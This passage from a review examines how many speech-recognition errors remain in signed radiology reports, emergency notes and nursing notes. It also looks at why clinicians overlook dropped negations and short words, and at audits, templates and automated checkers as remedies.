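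The number of readers also differed, because at Tygerberg only the transcribed reports had a second reader. The audits therefore compare a typist and a radiologist with software and a radiologist, and cannot show whether the software transcribes more words incorrectly than a typist does. This comparison is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to stop using transcriptionists, because removing the typist also removes a reader. A hospital could keep both the software and the second reader by using back-end dictation, which du Toit and colleagues suggest might be more cost-effective than leaving radiologists to edit alone.

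The typists' skill also matters. Tygerberg's two transcriptionists were experienced, but neither spoke English as a first language, and errors remained in 9.3% of the reports they typed, compared with 2.1% of typed reports at Aberdeen. The typists may not explain this difference, because the auditors may have applied different standards. Still, a hospital whose typists make more errors has less accuracy to lose by switching to speech recognition software.

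In each of the Tygerberg and Aberdeen audits, one person looked for the errors, and neither audit describes hiding which method had produced a report. Hiding it would have been difficult, since a phrase like "empty-handed dense" shows that the report came from speech recognition. An observer who expected speech recognition to do badly might have searched those reports harder. But for this bias to explain the whole difference at Tygerberg, the observer would have had to find every flawed recognised report and miss nearly two-thirds of the flawed transcribed ones, which is hard to believe. The finding that recognised reports contained more errors is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

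### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent research gives only indirect evidence of how many errors radiologists leave in signed reports today. A 2026 review by Atiku and colleagues puts the share of radiology reports with errors at 22% to nearly 50%, but this range leaves out the much lower rates at Aberdeen and Mayo.

In the largest recent count by human readers, from Kunming, China, Wang and colleagues had two senior radiologists read 95,582 reports from March to May 2025. The radiologists confirmed errors in 4,431 reports (4.6%). Before resolving their disagreements, the two agreed fairly well on which reports contained an error (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A senior radiologist had already reviewed each report, which probably lowered the rate. The count also included cases where the radiologist described a finding but left it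 out of the conclusion, which older audits of dictation would not usually have treated as errors.

*RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used software to check 571,264 final reports that a hospital in Wuhan produced between July 2022 and June 2023. The software flagged 4.19% of them, including 1.72% of X-ray reports, 4.29% of CT reports and 7.57% of MRI reports. Earlier audits would also predict the lowest rate for X-ray and the highest for MRI.

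The manual check in the Wuhan study casts doubt on that total. Two radiologists found 506 errors in 1,000 of the reports, and the software detected 437 of those. Across the full set, the software found only about 47 errors per 1,000 reports. The paper describes the 1,000 reports as randomly selected, but a random sample should not have nine times the rate of detectable errors in the full set. Either the sample was not typical or the two counts used different rules.

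It is also unclear how many of the Chinese errors came from speech recognition. One of Pan's examples has "left lung business" for "left lung upper lobe", because the Mandarin words for "business" and "upper lobe" sound alike. Speech recognition could produce that error, but so could typing. People commonly type Chinese by spelling out the sound of a word and picking the characters from a list, where it is easy to pick the wrong ones.

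*A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure. The study used language models to search 1,000 reports from MIMIC-III, a US archive of hospital records from 2001 to 2012. The best method flagged 88 reports, and physicians confirmed an error in 14 of them, or 1.4% of the 1,000. Nobody checked the unflagged reports, so the true rate could be higher. The method also discarded wording that the model classified as acceptable in routine practice, which would exclude many of the small slips that other auditors counted.

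In the most direct study of current dictation, *That Would Have Been Bad* (2025), Clark, Owen and colleagues filmed ten radiologists from the Welsh health service in a laboratory. Each radiologist reported on real, anonymised scans for half an hour, using a version of their usual Nuance software. Together they dictated about 150 reports, nearly all on X-rays. They made 217 corrections and left 25 errors, so they corrected about nine in ten of the problems that they or the researchers noticed. One radiologist had to restore a "no" that the software had dropped before "lymphadenopathy" (swollen lymph nodes). One of the remaining errors was "mildly" where the radiologist had said "markedly".

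Eight of the ten radiologists left at least one error, and one of them left ten of the 25 errors. At most about 17% of the reports contained an error, and the share was probably lower because some reports probably had several. The participants knew that they would delete each report as soon as they finished it and that no patient depended on the wording, so they may have proofread less carefully than they do at work.

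## Error rates in emergency, ward and clinic notes

Outside radiology, researchers have audited far fewer signed documents. Suzanne Blackley, in Zhou's group, led a review of 122 articles on speech recognition published from 1990 to October 2018. According to Zhou, radiology accounted for 39.3% of the articles (about 48), emergency medicine for 8.2% (about ten) and nursing for 6.6% (about eight). Only 23.8%, about 29 articles, analysed errors. If those 29 had the same mix of specialties as the full set, emergency medicine and nursing would have had two or three error analyses each in almost 29 years. Hodgson and Coiera (2015) found a similar imbalance in *Risks and benefits of speech recognition for clinical documentation*. Most of the 23 studies they reviewed compared speech recognition with transcription in radiology, and the methods varied widely.

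### One hundred emergency notes

Emergency medicine has one audit of signed notes comparable to the radiology audits, the study of 100 notes that Knudson describes. Scott Weiner and his colleagues randomly selected the notes from those that senior emergency physicians at a teaching hospital dictated between January and June 2012. The physicians used Nuance software, apparently without a transcriptionist. Two emergency physicians read the notes independently and sorted the errors into eight types.

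A sample of 100 notes contained 128 errors, and 71 of the notes had at least one. Nineteen of the errors, in 15 notes, were judged critical. With a sample this small, the true share of notes with a critical error could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%.

More than half of the errors were classified as enunciation errors, a very different pattern from the one in the signed notes in Zhou and colleagues' 2018 audit.

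| Type of error | Emergency notes, 2012 | Signed notes, 2018 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Enunciation | 69 (54%) | 58 (18%) |
| Deletion | 23 (18%) | 133 (41%) |
| Insertion | 15 (12%) | 81 (25%) |
| Nonsense | 14 (11%) | 12 (4%) |
| Other | 7 (5%) | 44 (13%) |

The emergency physicians seem to have worked from the text alone. They took the notes from the electronic record, and Weiner's remark that most errors made sense from context suggests that they inferred the intended words without a recording. Without the audio, nobody can tell whether an error came from poor enunciation. A reader who sees "defined homeopathic provider" may guess that the physician said "to find a", but can't tell whether the physician slurred the words or the software misheard clear speech. The 54% is better understood as the share of errors in which the wrong words sounded like a plausible intended phrase. The annotators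 also recorded no dictionary errors, but a reader can rarely tell from a note which words were missing from the software's dictionary.

The low share of deletions probably has the same cause. In the 2018 audit, which used recordings, signed notes contained 3.7 deletions and insertions for every enunciation error. At that ratio, the emergency notes would have had about 255 deletions and insertions instead of 38. The two sets of notes came from different dictation systems, so the gap is not an estimate of what the readers missed, but the total of 128 is probably too low. The annotators' agreement of 97.8% is weak evidence that they found most of the errors, because two people reading the same fluent text without the audio are likely to overlook the same ones.

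The figure of 71% makes emergency notes look much worse than the notes in the 2018 audit, of which 42.4% contained an error after signing. But the emergency notes had fewer errors each, at 1.3 compared with 1.5. The difference is in how the errors were distributed. If 128 errors fell at random on 100 notes, the expected share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (99/100)^128 ≈ 72%

which is almost exactly what Weiner's team found. In the 2018 audit, transcriptionists had already cleared many notes completely, while nearly every emergency note seems to have had a similar chance of keeping an error or two.

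Serious errors seem more common in the emergency notes. They had 19 critical errors per 100 notes, about twice the rate of clinically significant errors in the 2018 audit, even though "critical" was defined more narrowly and the readers apparently had no audio. Longer notes and stricter judges could each explain some of the difference.

Sheila Guston, then president of the transcriptionists' association, pointed out to Knudson that the audit covered one hospital, one software company and only physicians whose first language was English. A wider range of accents might have produced more errors. Tim Ruff of M*Modal, a speech recognition company, objected that the technology had improved considerably since 2012. Ruff had a commercial interest in saying so, but the age of the notes limits how much they reveal about newer software.

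An older and smaller comparison suggests that emergency departments, like radiology departments, got more accurate text from transcriptionists than from speech recognition. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* summarises a 2001 study in which two physicians dictated 47 emergency charts. Charts produced with speech recognition averaged 2.5 errors, and transcribed charts averaged 1.2. Speech recognition was faster, with a turnaround of under four minutes compared with about 40 for transcription. The review lists editing time as an outcome, but it is unclear from the summary whether the errors were counted before or after editing.

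### Typing against voice control

Atiku and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which speech recognition produced more errors than typing and slowed documentation by 16% to 18%. In those experiments, Tobias Hodgson, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera at Macquarie University in Sydney asked emergency clinicians to operate an electronic health record by voice, which is a broader task than dictation.

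In the first experiment, published in 2017, 35 clinicians completed set tasks, half with speech recognition and half with keyboard and mouse. In a simple task, they assigned themselves to a patient and recorded an assessment. In a complex one, they looked up the patient's vital signs, added a diagnosis, placed an order and wrote a discharge note. Speech recognition was 18.1% slower on average than keyboard and mouse, with little difference between simple tasks (17.0%) and complex ones (18.4%), according to ECRI's *Has Speech Recognition Software Advanced Enough for Safe Use with the EHR* (2017).

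The clinicians made 138 errors with speech recognition and 32 with keyboard and mouse, not counting typographical errors such as missing full stops. The researchers judged that 50 of the speech recognition errors and 13 of the keyboard and mouse errors could have caused major harm.

It is impossible to say how many of the 138 errors were recognition errors. *Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition* (Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera, 2018) labels 92 of them "integration/system", compared with two of the 32 typing errors. The label covers faults in the software, the hardware and the links between systems. The problems listed in the paper include misrecognised words, but also voice commands that led to the wrong chart, crashes and data entered in the wrong field. If the researchers treated every misrecognised word as a system fault, at most 92 errors were recognition errors, and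 the other 46 came only from what the clinician did or understood. An error could have more than one label, so the labels add up to more than 138.

The 138 are not all retained errors either, because the researchers also counted some mistakes that the clinician noticed and corrected.

Hodgson and colleagues suspected that poor integration had put speech recognition at a disadvantage, so they changed the system before repeating the experiment in 2016. They rewrote the voice commands to work from any part of the record, moved the system to a more reliable network, installed newer software and switched on the spellchecker. Thirty-five clinicians took part, including 13 from the first experiment. Typographical errors fell from 465 to 150 across both methods, and 11 kinds of error disappeared, including entries for the wrong patient. But the number of other errors hardly changed, at 137 with speech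 recognition and 26 with typing. Simple tasks now took equally long with both methods, while complex tasks still took 16.9% longer with speech recognition.

Errors labelled "integration/system" rose from 92 to 98 after changes intended to reduce them. Hodgson and colleagues acknowledge that the changes may have failed to fix the main faults or introduced new ones. Many of the errors under that label may instead have been misrecognised words, which better links between systems would not prevent.

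The clinicians also found the record harder to use by voice, giving it a usability score of 61, compared with 67 for keyboard and mouse (Hodgson, 2022, *Evaluating the use of speech recognition for electronic health record documentation*). Hodgson and colleagues suggest that speech recognition may suit long passages of text better than menus and navigation. That would fit the small Boston experiment, in which physicians dictated whole notes and the typed notes kept more errors than the dictated ones. The Sydney results are therefore a reason for caution about controlling a record by voice, but they provide little evidence of how many errors remain in a dictated note after its author has signed it.

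### Ward notes

The Seattle study of hospital progress notes by Lybarger and colleagues gives some idea of how much physicians had to correct, but it cannot show how many errors they overlooked. In a small test with set texts, the software got about 5% of the words wrong. In the real notes, short edits to medical terms, numbers, negations and words for the patient's sex affected an average of 22 words per draft, or about 3% of what the physician had dictated. Some of these edits changed the physician's own wording, so corrected software errors of these kinds probably made up a smaller share of the dictated words.

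Of the nine physicians, five dictated most of each note and edited it heavily, three dictated only a small part and added the rest at a workstation, and one dictated entire notes and changed very little. The software may have transcribed this last physician's speech unusually accurately, or the physician may have signed notes that contained many errors.

### Nurses correcting their own reports

In *Evaluation and comparison of errors on nursing notes* (2022), Peivandi, Ahmadian and colleagues counted errors before and after correction. They asked 70 nurses at three hospitals in Kerman, Iran, to write an admission note by hand and with two Persian speech recognition programs. Neither program included medical vocabulary, so the researchers first added more than 500 terms to one and almost 700 to the other. The nurses dictated at their usual nursing stations, then reviewed and corrected the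 text.

| Method | Errors per report before correction | Errors per report after correction | Reports with an error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online program | 6.80 | 0.35 | 20 of 70 (28.6%) |
| Offline program | 4.60 | 0.12 | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Handwriting | 0.04 | – | 3 of 70 (4.3%) |

The nurses left about 5% of errors uncorrected with the online program and 3% with the offline one. These rates are close to the 4% in the 2018 audit, although the nurses had no transcriptionist, and far below the two in five errors that physicians left in the Boston experiment.

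The nurses had some advantages in catching errors. The researchers had asked them to find and correct mistakes, which busy staff may do less carefully when nobody is studying them. Software without a full medical vocabulary also tends to make mistakes that are easy to spot. The count of errors left after correction may be too low, because a researcher identified them by reading the reports, a nurse confirmed them, and the paper doesn't mention checking the reports against recordings.

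Peivandi and colleagues may also have undercounted errors in the handwritten notes. They included misspelled, missing and added words but not illegible ones, although they name illegibility as one of the main problems with paper records.

### Specialties without an audit of signed documents

Elsewhere, researchers have mostly measured the software's raw accuracy, users' opinions of it or the speed of the work. None of the studies in this table reports how many errors remained in signed documents.

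| Specialty | Material | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | 206 reports, Canada, 2003 | Accuracy of the software and of transcriptionists | 93.6% and 99.6% |
| Endocrinology and psychiatry | 2,354 reports, US, 2003 | Productivity with speech recognition, compared with ordinary transcription | Endocrinology 87%, psychiatry 56% to 63% |
| Psychiatry | 12 physicians, Canada, 2010 | Opinions | Half preferred speech recognition |
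| Dentistry | 4 people, US, 2007 | Share of a charting task completed by voice | 82% to 100%, depending on the software |
| Nursing | 100 documents of 7,277 words in total | Words the software recognised correctly | 72.5% |

The first four rows come from *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care*. The pathology software averaged 6.7 recognition errors per report, compared with 0.4 for transcriptionists, so a pathologist editing alone would have had far more to correct. The number of those errors that pathologists would have left uncorrected is unknown. A later study of 5,011 pathology reports found that the share signed out within a day rose from 22% to 36% after the department adopted speech recognition, but this increase does not show whether pathologists read the reports more or less carefully.

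In the 2003 productivity trial, transcriptionists took an average of 65 minutes to produce a psychiatric report with speech recognition, including the recording time, and 38 minutes without it. They may have had more errors to correct than their colleagues in endocrinology, where speech recognition was slightly faster, but productivity also varied with the author and the secretary. *Speech recognition software and electronic psychiatric progress notes* reports that psychiatrists saw no significant saving of time or effect on the quality of care, but their opinions do not show whether errors explain the slower reports.

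The nursing figure in the last row comes from *Benchmarking Clinical Speech Recognition and Information Extraction*, which tried several specialist vocabularies on the same recordings. The nursing vocabulary did best overall, even when the patient's illness belonged to another specialty. For patients with heart disease, the cardiology vocabulary got more words right in only four of 25 documents. The way nurses speak may have affected the software's accuracy more than the disease they were describing.

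### What newer recognisers get wrong

Atiku and colleagues reviewed 32 studies published between 2008 and 2025 but mislabelled some of the error rates. They list "word error rates" of 71% in emergency notes and 97% to 98% in nursing documentation. These figures are the shares of documents with at least one error, the first from Weiner's audit and the second from the nurses' uncorrected reports from Kerman. The Persian programs the nurses used got more than 96% of individual words right. The review's conclusion that up to 70% of notes contain errors also appears to rest on the emergency notes from 2012.

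The review's more useful range comes from an earlier review, which found word error rates from 0.1% in controlled dictation to over 50% in conversations with several speakers. Conversation is harder to transcribe because people interrupt each other, speak less clearly and answer with sounds that are not words. *The impact of using AI-powered voice-to-text technology for clinical documentation* describes a test on 36 re-enacted primary care consultations, in which Google's recogniser got 11.8% of words wrong and Amazon's 12.8%. When sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" carried clinical information, both misrecognised at least 94% of them, so a patient's yes or no could be lost from the transcript.

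Error rates still vary widely between products. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* counted errors in four commercial systems' transcripts of simulated consultations and found averages from about six to 22 per consultation. O’Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial systems on dental records in *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*. Both studies measured the accuracy of the transcription, not of signed records.

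The gap between the two health systems in the 2018 audit shows that a speech recogniser's raw accuracy does not predict how many errors will remain in signed notes. Better recognisers should still leave clinicians with fewer errors to find.

### Comparing specialties

The published figures are 71% for emergency physicians, 42.4% for the mixed notes of the 2018 audit, and 10% or 28.6% for the Kerman nurses. They are not a reliable comparison of specialties, because the studies differed in other ways that could each have affected the figures more than specialty did. The emergency physicians had no transcriptionist and did not know that anyone would audit their notes, the physicians in the 2018 audit had a transcriptionist's help, and the nurses were correcting errors at a researcher's request. Only the 2018 audit used recordings, which would have raised its count relative to the others.

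Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between specialties in signed notes, but they had only 217 notes split among many specialties and could have missed a modest difference. Surgeons' drafts had fewer errors than those of other specialties, but this advantage was gone by sign-off. A specialty whose dictation the software transcribes more accurately therefore does not necessarily have more accurate signed notes.

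## Why signing clinicians leave errors in place

Clinicians may sign a document that contains an error because they did not read it or read it too quickly. They may also know so well what the text should say that they see those words instead of the ones on the screen. Or the text may look correct, so even a careful reader would accept it. Auditors see only the finished document, so most evidence on causes comes from other research, including filmed dictations, a survey of clinicians and laboratory experiments on proofreading.

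### Documents that nobody read

Some clinicians openly say they do not read their dictated text. In Medical Economics' *Dictated, but not read*, a practice says it produces too many reports and notes to review, so it often files transcriptions unread with those words stamped on them. The magazine replies that the doctors will miss errors such as a lost "not", and that a lawyer could use the stamp against them in a malpractice trial.

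CMPA's *Dictated but not read* (2016), advice from the association that defends Canadian doctors in legal cases, explains why doctors put this notice on their reports. It lets them send the text to the patient's chart or the referring doctor without delay, while warning readers that the author has not checked it. Some authors check the text days later, but others never do, and the notice stays on the record. CMPA thinks a court would be unlikely to accept convenience as a reason for leaving a report unchecked. It advises colleagues to contact the author before relying on such a report if an error could have serious consequences, and warns that they too could be sued.

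Clinicians who mark a record "dictated but not read" admit that they have not verified the text, so the phrase cannot replace a signature. AAPC, a US association of medical coders, advises that the phrase does not authenticate a record and that federal auditors would probably treat the service as never provided.

Other physicians sign their notes but add a disclaimer about speech recognition errors. Beaumont, a Michigan hospital group, found a number of its physicians doing this and told them that the disclaimer gave them no legal protection and drew attention to possible errors. AAPC gives similar advice.

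Neither notice shows how often clinicians sign without reading. The first usually marks text that the author has not signed, but the audits sampled signed documents. The second is probably a stock phrase that appears whether or not the physician read the note closely.

Zhou and colleagues state in their 2018 audit that clinicians "often only superficially review" their notes. They cite the emergency department audit, which counted errors in signed notes but did not observe anyone reviewing them. Their own audit provides more direct evidence, because 16 of the signed notes still contained a conspicuous blank left by a transcriptionist.

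### Reading in a hurry

Patient Safety Solutions' *More on Speech Recognition Software Errors* (2018) identifies time pressure as usually the main cause, because clinicians hurry through each report to get to the next. Slovis, an emergency physician quoted in *Will jurors believe it was really just a typo*, says that a doctor who has seen 20 patients on a shift can easily speed-read. Slovis has more than once seen the "not" dropped from "chest pain not associated with exertion", which turns a reassuring remark into a warning sign of heart disease.

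None of the audits measured how long clinicians spent reading. Zhou's team filmed 15 Boston physicians dictating real notes and asked them how much of their documentation time they spent correcting errors. Eight said 1% to 10%, and four said 11% to 25%. One other physician estimated one minute per patient, and another estimated three. These figures include corrections made during dictation, so they do not show how long the physicians spent on a final read.

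The location of errors is weak evidence of hurried reading. In the Michigan audit of CT reports, 63 of the 96 errors were in the findings section and 18 in the concluding impression, according to AuntMinnie. Radiologists may have checked the impression more carefully than the findings, but the findings section is usually longer, so it has more room for errors.

In laboratory tests, students who spent more time proofreading found more errors, but extra time does not solve the problem. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) asked 24 people aged 18 to 24 and 24 people aged 64 to 79 to correct passages of about 350 words. Each passage contained eight spelling errors, eight grammar errors and eight errors of meaning, such as "many" swapped with "few". Participants had seven minutes per passage, enough time to read at less than one word a second.

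Participants in Shafto's study corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and only 39% of the errors of meaning. Younger participants corrected 66% of all errors, compared with 53% for the older group. In passages where bold italics marked every error, participants corrected 83% of the errors, compared with 59% in unmarked passages, so more than half of their failures in the unmarked passages came from not noticing the error.

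Physicians know their subject and patients, which should make errors of meaning easier for them to spot than for Shafto's participants. But those participants knew that the passages contained errors, and they met about seven per 100 words, roughly the density of an unedited draft in the 2018 audit. After transcriptionists edited the drafts in that audit, physicians met about 0.4 errors per 100 words. Readers who rarely find errors may search less carefully.

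### Proofreading one's own words

Clinicians reviewing their own dictation know what they meant to say. Patient Safety Solutions suggests that they may therefore see what they expect, particularly just after dictating. It also describes showing medical orders with obvious omissions to audiences, who filled in the gaps without noticing ("of course they meant milligrams"). Those audiences had not written the orders, so people can also fill in missing words when reading someone else's text.

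Experiments on whether people miss more errors in their own writing have produced mixed results. In one, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life and proofread it 20 minutes later. They found fewer errors (such as "the best part of student like is socializing") in their own essay than in an unfamiliar one by another student. But they found more errors in another student's essay if they had first read a correct version of it. After repeating the experiment with a two-week gap, the researchers attributed the students' difficulty with their own essays to extreme familiarity with the text rather than to having written it. Two later eye-tracking experiments found that students were not significantly worse at proofreading their own texts, even when they had studied them to become overfamiliar with them.

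Other research on familiar text also conflicts, and the evidence that authorship makes clinicians worse proofreaders is weak. *Proofreading familiar text* reports that people found errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* describes a study that found the opposite. It also describes studies in which typing out a passage helped people notice misspellings later, but writing an essay from its contents did not. Dictating a note is more like writing an essay than copying a passage, so clinicians may get little benefit from having produced the text.

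A physician who took the patient's history may also remember an allergy that the software dropped from a list, an advantage of checking one's own note that these experiments did not test.

The audits do not show whether waiting before rereading helps. According to Patient Safety Solutions, Quint's team in Michigan suggested that radiologists might find more errors if they reviewed a report 6 to 24 hours after dictating it. In the 2018 audit, physicians reviewed half of the notes after about a day or longer but removed only 29% of the remaining errors overall, so a delay does not guarantee thorough correction. The delay could still have helped somewhat, but the audit did not compare prompt and late reviews.

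The student experiments provide limited support for waiting. If the difficulty comes from extreme familiarity, it should fade with time, but the experiments used gaps of 20 minutes and two weeks, not 6 to 24 hours. Any benefit would probably be limited to errors visible in the text, such as garbled phrases. Waiting could make omissions harder to catch, because a physician who has forgotten dictating "as needed" after a dose of oxycodone is less likely to notice that the words are missing.

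### Errors that look correct

In the filmed experiment in Boston, ten physicians each worked through two simulated outpatient visits and wrote two notes for each visit, one dictated and one typed. They corrected the dictated notes on their own. Zhou reports that the 26 recognition errors they left in those 20 notes were all in punctuation or non-medical words, including pronouns, articles and negations.

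The physicians corrected all eight errors in medical terms, such as diagnoses, procedures and drug names, but only 29 of the other 55 (53%). If they had corrected 37 errors at random, they would have had about a 1% chance of including all eight medical ones. They evidently read at least some of the text, but were much better at noticing a wrong medical term than a wrong short word. Some of the words they overlooked, such as negations, could matter clinically.

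Typed notes contained far more errors, but the physicians corrected nearly all of them as they worked.

| | Typed notes | Dictated notes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the physicians corrected | 678 | 82 |
| Errors they left | 57 | 30 |
| Average length | 181 words | 321 words |
| Errors left per 100 words | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The difference between 57 and 30 errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), although the gap is wider after accounting for note length. Most of the errors left in typed notes were minor misspellings, so the counts do not show that typed notes were more dangerous.

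The physicians left 8% of the errors in their typed notes uncorrected, but 41% of the recognition errors in their dictated notes. General carelessness would not explain this gap, because the same people wrote both kinds of notes. However, typists often feel a slip as it happens and can correct it without proofreading, so the gap partly reflects the difference between typing and proofreading.

In interviews afterward, the physicians did not describe the errors that the cameras had recorded. Eight of the ten listed names among the most common errors and six listed drug names, while four each mentioned grammar, numbers and pronouns. In the recordings, pronouns and articles accounted for 20 of the 63 errors and other general English words for 16. Only six fell into the category of medical terms and abbreviations. (Zhou does not explain why this is lower than the eight medical errors that physicians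 corrected.)

The physicians may have mentioned drug names but not articles such as "the" because people can remember only the errors they noticed, and a misrecognised drug name is easier to notice. But the physicians may also have been thinking of their everyday dictation, which could include more names than notes about fictional patients.

Goss, Blackley and colleagues (2019) surveyed a larger group for the project in *A clinician survey of using speech recognition for clinical documentation*. They contacted 1,731 users of speech recognition at two medical centres, in Boston and Colorado, and received 348 replies, of which 245 were usable. Of these 245 respondents, 43.7% reported seeing five or fewer errors per document, 75.5% reported ten or fewer, and 7.3% reported more than 20.

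Many of the survey respondents who reported five or fewer errors may have been right, since front-end software made about three errors per note in the filmed experiment. The 2018 audit found far more, an average of 38 per draft, but it covered back-end dictation, and the survey excluded clinicians who used only that method.

Their estimates of severity differed more from the audit. Of the respondents, 69.0% thought that a quarter or fewer of the errors were clinically significant, and 19.6% thought half or more were. The physicians who judged the drafts in the 2018 audit considered 5.7% of the errors significant. Respondents may have remembered serious errors better than trivial ones, or used a looser definition. Only a fifth of the clinicians contacted replied, and most respondents had used their system for less than a year.

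Studies of eye movements help explain how people overlook short words they have looked at. In one experiment, 51 students read sentences and then answered whether anything had been wrong with them. The students noticed a repeated noun 90% of the time, a missing "the" 68% and a repeated "the" only 46%. Even when their eyes had landed on both copies of "the", they missed the repetition about a third of the time.

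Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, review several studies from their own laboratory and find that when readers fail to report an error, their eye movements generally show no sign that they registered it. Staub, McMurray and Wickett (2024), in *Perceptual inference corrects function word errors in reading*, report the same for errors in function words, which are short grammatical words such as "the" and "of". One explanation is that readers infer the sentence the writer probably meant, and so never perceive the error.

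Physicians may overlook some errors in short words, such as a repeated "the", because they mentally correct the text as they read, even though the error is visible to someone looking for it. They may miss others because the text gives no sign that anything is wrong, as when the software drops the "no" before "intracranial haemorrhage".

### What the audits can tell apart

When auditors find errors by reading only the text, the clinicians who signed it could have found them too. In the Michigan audit, 19 of the 96 errors were nonsense phrases, according to AuntMinnie. The radiologists must have skipped these phrases, read them too quickly or seen what they expected to see.

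The 2018 audit can test whether physicians left errors mainly because they had not read the documents. A physician who signs a note unread leaves every kind of error in it. Suppose that a share *r* of the errors were in documents that physicians read, that *r* is the same for every kind of error, and that readers corrected a share *c* of a particular kind. Then

net removal = *r* × *c*

In discharge summaries and operative notes, physicians removed 14 of the 20 nonsense errors (70%) but only 18 of the 135 deletions (13%). Physicians can correct errors only in documents they read, so the figure for nonsense errors implies that they read at least 70% of the documents. In those documents, they therefore corrected at most 19% of the deletions (0.13 ÷ 0.70) and left at least four in five.

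Failure to read may explain many retained errors, but it cannot explain why so many deletions remained in hospital documents. This conclusion rests on only 20 nonsense errors, but it does not depend on the exact rate at which physicians removed them. If they had removed only half, the maximum share of deletions that readers could have corrected would rise to 27%. The conclusion also does not depend on combining two types of document. In operative notes alone, physicians removed ten of 15 nonsense errors and five of 48 deletions, which gives a maximum of 16%.

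In office notes, by contrast, physicians removed 23 of 39 deletion errors (59%) and five of 11 nonsense errors (45%). Some may have remembered the consultation well enough to restore missing words, or the missing words may have left obvious gaps. The counts are small, so a few physicians who rewrote their notes heavily could also account for the result.

The audits cannot show whether clinicians miss errors because they are hurried or because they already know what the text should say. In both cases, they are likely to miss short words and mistakes that read smoothly. Researchers could test this by giving the same draft to the clinician who dictated it and to a colleague who had the patient's record, and timing both. If the colleague found errors that the dictating clinician missed in the same reading time, expectation would be the more likely cause.

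## What reduces the errors left after signing

In the 2018 audit, transcriptionists with access to the recording removed 94% of the errors in the software's drafts. A department that stops using transcriptionists needs a cheaper way to catch errors. Radiology departments have tried telling radiologists about their errors and replacing dictated text with templates, and researchers have built software that checks reports.

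### Audit and feedback

The share of signed reports with an error fell during the 40 months that transcriptionists proofread reports at the Mayo Clinic, and Ringler and colleagues suggest that regular feedback may have helped. The transcriptionists read about 36 of each radiologist's reports a month, so on average they would have found three or four with an error. Hearing about these errors could help radiologists who believe they make few, as many of those surveyed in Michigan did.

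The audit covered every radiologist and had no comparison group without feedback, so the fall does not show that feedback worked. Over the 40 months, the radiologists also gained practice with the software, some probably left, and the transcriptionists may have become more lenient about borderline wording. The published figure is also ambiguous, so the fall may have been very small.

A hospital could test feedback by auditing all its radiologists but at first sending the results to only half of them, chosen at random. If feedback works, error rates should fall sooner in that half.

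The evidence from Cork is weaker still, because the published accounts of its error rate conflict. The department also started its audit after someone noticed mistakes. If they were noticed during an unusually bad period, the error rate would probably have fallen afterward even without feedback.

In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists gives departments an audit target of errors in fewer than 5% of reports. A department compares its results with the target, makes changes and measures again. The target is much harder to meet for long reports. If errors fell at random, 200-word CT reports would need fewer than about one error per 3,900 words to meet it, while 50-word X-ray reports could have four times that error rate. The signed notes in the 2018 audit had about one error per 330 words.

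The target is also a poor test of individual doctors when audits are small. NHS Grampian appears to have checked 50 reports from each doctor. With a sample of that size, a radiologist with a true error rate of 4% would miss the target about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% would meet it about one time in nine. If a department gave feedback only to those who missed the target, some would do better in the next audit by luck alone.

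Auditors can give feedback only on the errors they find, and without the recording they will rarely find a dropped "no" if the sentence still reads normally. Software that compares a resident's draft with the version a senior radiologist signs can give feedback on such errors too, because the senior can check the draft against the images. Vosshenrich and colleagues describe such tools as a way to show residents their recurring errors, but their Basel study did not test whether residents who saw the comparisons made fewer errors later.

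### Templates and prefilled text

A template can prevent recognition errors only in words that the radiologist no longer has to dictate. This may explain why, in 2012, C. Matthew Hawkins and colleagues found no difference in error rate between freely dictated reports and reports based on a standard template. The template came with patient and examination details already filled in, but radiologists still had to dictate the content.

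The department later adopted structured reports throughout. In *Creation and Implementation of Department-Wide Structured Reports*, Hawkins, Hall and colleagues (2014) had two radiologists check a random sample of 644 structured reports against the audio files, which few radiology audits have done. They compared the results with those for 311 reports from the earlier study. The structured reports had a lower error rate, according to the headline of AuntMinnie's *Structured radiology reports reduce error rate*, but 37% of them still contained an error. About half of the errors were minor mistakes in grammar or punctuation.

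Other changes between the two periods could have contributed to the fall, as at the Mayo Clinic. In the Basel comparison, seniors changed a tenth as many words in the findings where residents used templates. This also suggests a benefit, but the comparison was between different departments.

Prefilled text also creates a new kind of error, because a radiologist can forget to delete a normal finding that does not apply. If a template includes "The gallbladder is normal" and the radiologist dictates a conclusion about gallstones, a reader can see the contradiction. But if the radiologist sees the gallstones and forgets to mention them, nothing in the report contradicts the false finding. Software may not catch even the visible contradictions. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists leftover template text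 among the errors that the models missed.

### How automated checkers work

Li Zhou's dictation project in Boston, funded by the US agency AHRQ, also aimed to detect recognition errors automatically. Its final report (AHRQ, 2019) proposes using a detector to correct the output of dictation software or to help other programs handle errors in the notes they process.

The simplest detectors use the same kind of word counts as a speech recogniser's language model. They calculate how likely each word is, given the words before it, and flag those that fall below a cut-off. They would flag "boy" in "No boy metastases" because "boy" rarely follows "no" in radiology reports.

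This method can miss errors because the recogniser has already used similar counts of word sequences to choose its words, so many of its errors are also likely sequences. For example, "intracranial haemorrhage" is common with or without "no" in front of it, so the method may not catch a "no" that was wrongly dropped or added.

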